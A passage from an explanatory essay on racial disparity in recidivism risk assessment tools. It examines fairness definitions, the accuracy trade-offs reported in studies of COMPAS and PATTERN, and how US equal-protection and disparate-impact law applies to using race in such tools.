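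| Extra risk in group A at the same record | Gap between average forecasts, with race | Gap without race | Loss in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points | 0.0001 |
| 5 points | 11.0 points | 6.5 points | 0.0006 |
| 10 points | 16.0 points | 6.9 points | 0.0023 |

In the middle row, leaving out race reduces the gap by more than four points, and the loss in accuracy is about as small as the loss for men in Georgia. Excluding race can therefore narrow the gap noticeably with little loss of accuracy. But a gap of at least six points remains in every row, because more people in group A have long records.

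Excluding race guarantees that two people with the same record get the same score, even if the groups' average scores differ. If that is the purpose of exclusion, the remaining gap is not a failure, but it is one if the purpose is to make the averages equal.

Changing the list of predictors may not be the best way to reduce racial disparity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*, Berk (2021) sees growing evidence that most of the unfairness in risk assessment tools comes from their data, such as records of arrests motivated by racial hostility. He argues that remedies should be applied where they can do the most good, and that this is currently unlikely to be the algorithm.

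### Using race to make a tool fairer

Ignoring a characteristic can itself be unfair. New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* gives the example of women in Broward County, who are less likely to be arrested again than men with similar characteristics. A tool that treats women as if they were men can overstate their risk and lead to unnecessary detention, so some jurisdictions use separate tools for women.

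The same can happen with race. Including it in PATTERN, the risk assessment tool used in federal prisons, would correct the overprediction of general recidivism for Black women, but it would also raise predicted violent recidivism for Black men. An agency that used race only when it helped Black prisoners would need a reason other than accuracy for doing so.

In *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020) respond to people who oppose algorithms as possibly harmful to racial justice. Using a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision, they argue that trade-offs between kinds of fairness are inherent in predicting recidivism, whether a person or an algorithm does it. A judge who refuses to use a risk score therefore still has to make these trade-offs.

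*Reprogramming Fairness* (2020), a student article in a Columbia law journal, goes further and proposes sentencing algorithms modeled on affirmative action in higher education. Its standard is **equalized odds**, which requires false positive rates and false negative rates to each be equal across racial groups. When groups have different base rates, meeting this standard usually means treating people with the same estimated risk differently by race.

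Issues in Science and Technology's *What is "Fair"?* quotes a team of Stanford researchers who object to this. They say a tool that deliberately gave white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants would violate a basic principle of equal treatment. The article leaves open whether such a design would be ethical or constitutional.

The objection does not apply to correcting PATTERN's scores for Black women, because the correction would give equally risky people the same score. But it would also give different scores to a Black woman and a white woman with the same record. "Equal treatment" can mean the same score for the same record or the same score for the same risk, and these conflict only if race helps predict reoffending beyond what the record predicts. Studies of accuracy can measure how much the two conflict, but choosing between them depends on values.

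### How much accuracy does fairness cost?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a fairer tool need not make the public less safe. First, they argue that many models can predict about equally well, so a developer can often find one with smaller racial disparities without losing accuracy. The results from Georgia support this, since models with similar accuracy differed in their disparities. Second, they argue that arrests are a biased measure of crime, so a tool that is worse at predicting arrests may not be worse at predicting crime.

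They also trained a series of models on COMPAS records, using a method that makes a model fairer in stages. One set of models aimed at **demographic parity**, which means rating the same share of each group as low risk. Accuracy fell from 76% to 52.5% for Black people and from 82% to 78% for everyone else. In another set, which aimed at equalized odds, accuracy fell from 74% to 69% for Black people and rose from 80% to 82% for everyone else. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the two sets of results equivalent, but the loss of accuracy for Black people was about five times as large under demographic parity.

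These percentages apparently do not measure accuracy in predicting crime or even arrest. The main dataset contains COMPAS scores but no information on who reoffended, so they seem to measure how well each model reproduces COMPAS's own ratings. To study reoffending, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used follow-up records from Broward County. The next table is calculated from their counts for 1,244 people, of whom 441 reoffended:

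| Model | Reoffenders flagged | Others wrongly flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model in the parity test | 210 | 90 | 321 |
| Demographic parity | 20 | 3 | 424 |
| Ordinary model in the equalized odds test | 290 | 141 | 292 |
| Equalized odds | 180 | 39 | 300 |

(Cofone and Khern-am-nuai define "false positive" in two opposite ways. The table assumes that a "positive" in their counts is a person rated low risk. On the other reading, 58% of the Black defendants and 71% of the others would have reoffended, which contradicts other analyses of Broward County.)

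The demographic parity model rated 98% of people as low risk. It treated the groups alike mainly because it flagged almost nobody, much like the "trivial" solution in the Georgia contest. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have produced 441 errors, only 17 more than this model made. The test is therefore of little use for estimating how much accuracy an agency would lose with a fair tool it might adopt.

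The equalized odds model made only eight more errors overall than the ordinary model, but it missed 110 more reoffenders and wrongly flagged 102 fewer people. If missing a reoffender is twice as bad as wrongly flagging someone, the total penalty rises from 443 to 561. With the weights reversed, it falls from 433 to 339. Whether the model looks better or worse than the ordinary one therefore depends on which mistake one considers more serious.

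Much of this change may be unrelated to fairness, because the equalized odds model flagged only about half as many people as the ordinary one. An agency could get a similar change by raising the cut-off for everyone. The error rates also did not become equal in the follow-up records. Among people who did not reoffend, the model wrongly flagged 7.5% of Black people and 2.7% of others.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a fairness constraint does not reduce safety if it corrects for no more than the bias in arrests. They acknowledge that it could correct too much. Ruling that out requires knowing the size of the bias, which their estimate of a 12% to 19% racial gap does not establish. They describe the gap in one place as a difference in recidivism rates and in another as a difference in risk scores, and the main dataset contains only scores. They say they controlled for criminal history,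 but the variables they list, such as age, sex, marital status and custody status, do not include a count of prior arrests.

Their argument is stronger for drug arrests than for violent arrests, where the evidence of bias is weaker. Correcting for a bias that does not exist could make forecasts of violence less accurate. They suggest not using drug arrests to predict recidivism at all.

They mainly criticize earlier work by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who held that meeting common definitions of fairness must, in theory, sacrifice some public safety. This is true if arrests measure crime correctly and the original model is already the best possible for public safety, because a fairness restriction cannot improve it. It need not be true if arrests are a biased measure of crime. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how well arrests measure crime, and more precise estimates of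 how well a model predicts arrests will not settle that.

### What American law allows

The Supreme Court's clearest statement about race and future dangerousness came in *Buck v. Davis* (2017). A Texas prisoner's own lawyers had presented an expert who suggested that their client was more likely to be violent because he was Black, and the jury had sentenced him to death. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority, "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are." But the case was about the failings of the prisoner's lawyers, so it did not decide whether a statistical tool may use race. Roberts was also writing about punishment, whereas Philadelphia's tool determines how closely officers supervise people.

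The constitutional guarantee of equal protection is the broader limit. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a policy narrowly tailored to it. Preventing violence could count as a compelling purpose, but an agency would struggle to show that it needed to use race if a race-blind model predicted nearly as well. The studies of accuracy are therefore relevant to whether using race is legal, though they cannot settle whether it is morally right.

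Courts apply a less demanding standard to sex than to race. Nairobi Law Monthly's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes the case of Eric Loomis, who argued in a Wisconsin court that COMPAS discriminated by taking gender into account. The court rejected the argument because including gender made the tool more accurate.

Sonja Starr, a law professor whom Popp quotes, thinks that using gender and socioeconomic facts in sentencing tools also raises serious constitutional concerns. She calls sentencing based on such tools "overt discrimination", so leaving out race alone would not meet her objection. Berk replied to such critics that judges also compare the person in front of them with similar people they have seen before, but rely only on intuition and experience. This is a good argument for testing forecasts, whoever makes them, but it does not show which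 characteristics a judge or a tool may use.

Tools that use only the correlates of race are much harder to challenge. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Popp that an equal protection claim against the federal government requires discriminatory intent. An algorithm is therefore largely immune if it picks up racial patterns without anyone intending it to. Popp reports that the rule is different for states, but in *Arlington Heights* (1977) the Supreme Court required proof of intent in claims against state and local governments too.

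Some civil rights laws also prohibit **disparate impact**, which occurs when a practice that seems neutral harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that these laws cover areas such as employment, housing and lending, but not every kind of decision. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules.

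The law on using race to correct a tool is less settled. *Reprogramming Fairness* used university admissions as its model, but in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think fairness constraints can still be lawful, because the constraints correct a bias the algorithm adds and do not require the tool to classify people by race. They cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that using race to decide which other facts belong in an algorithm is not necessarily unlawful discrimination. Her argument fits Pennsylvania's approach better than it fits separate cut-offs for Black and white defendants. Pennsylvania used race to estimate the weights and then applied the same formula to everyone.
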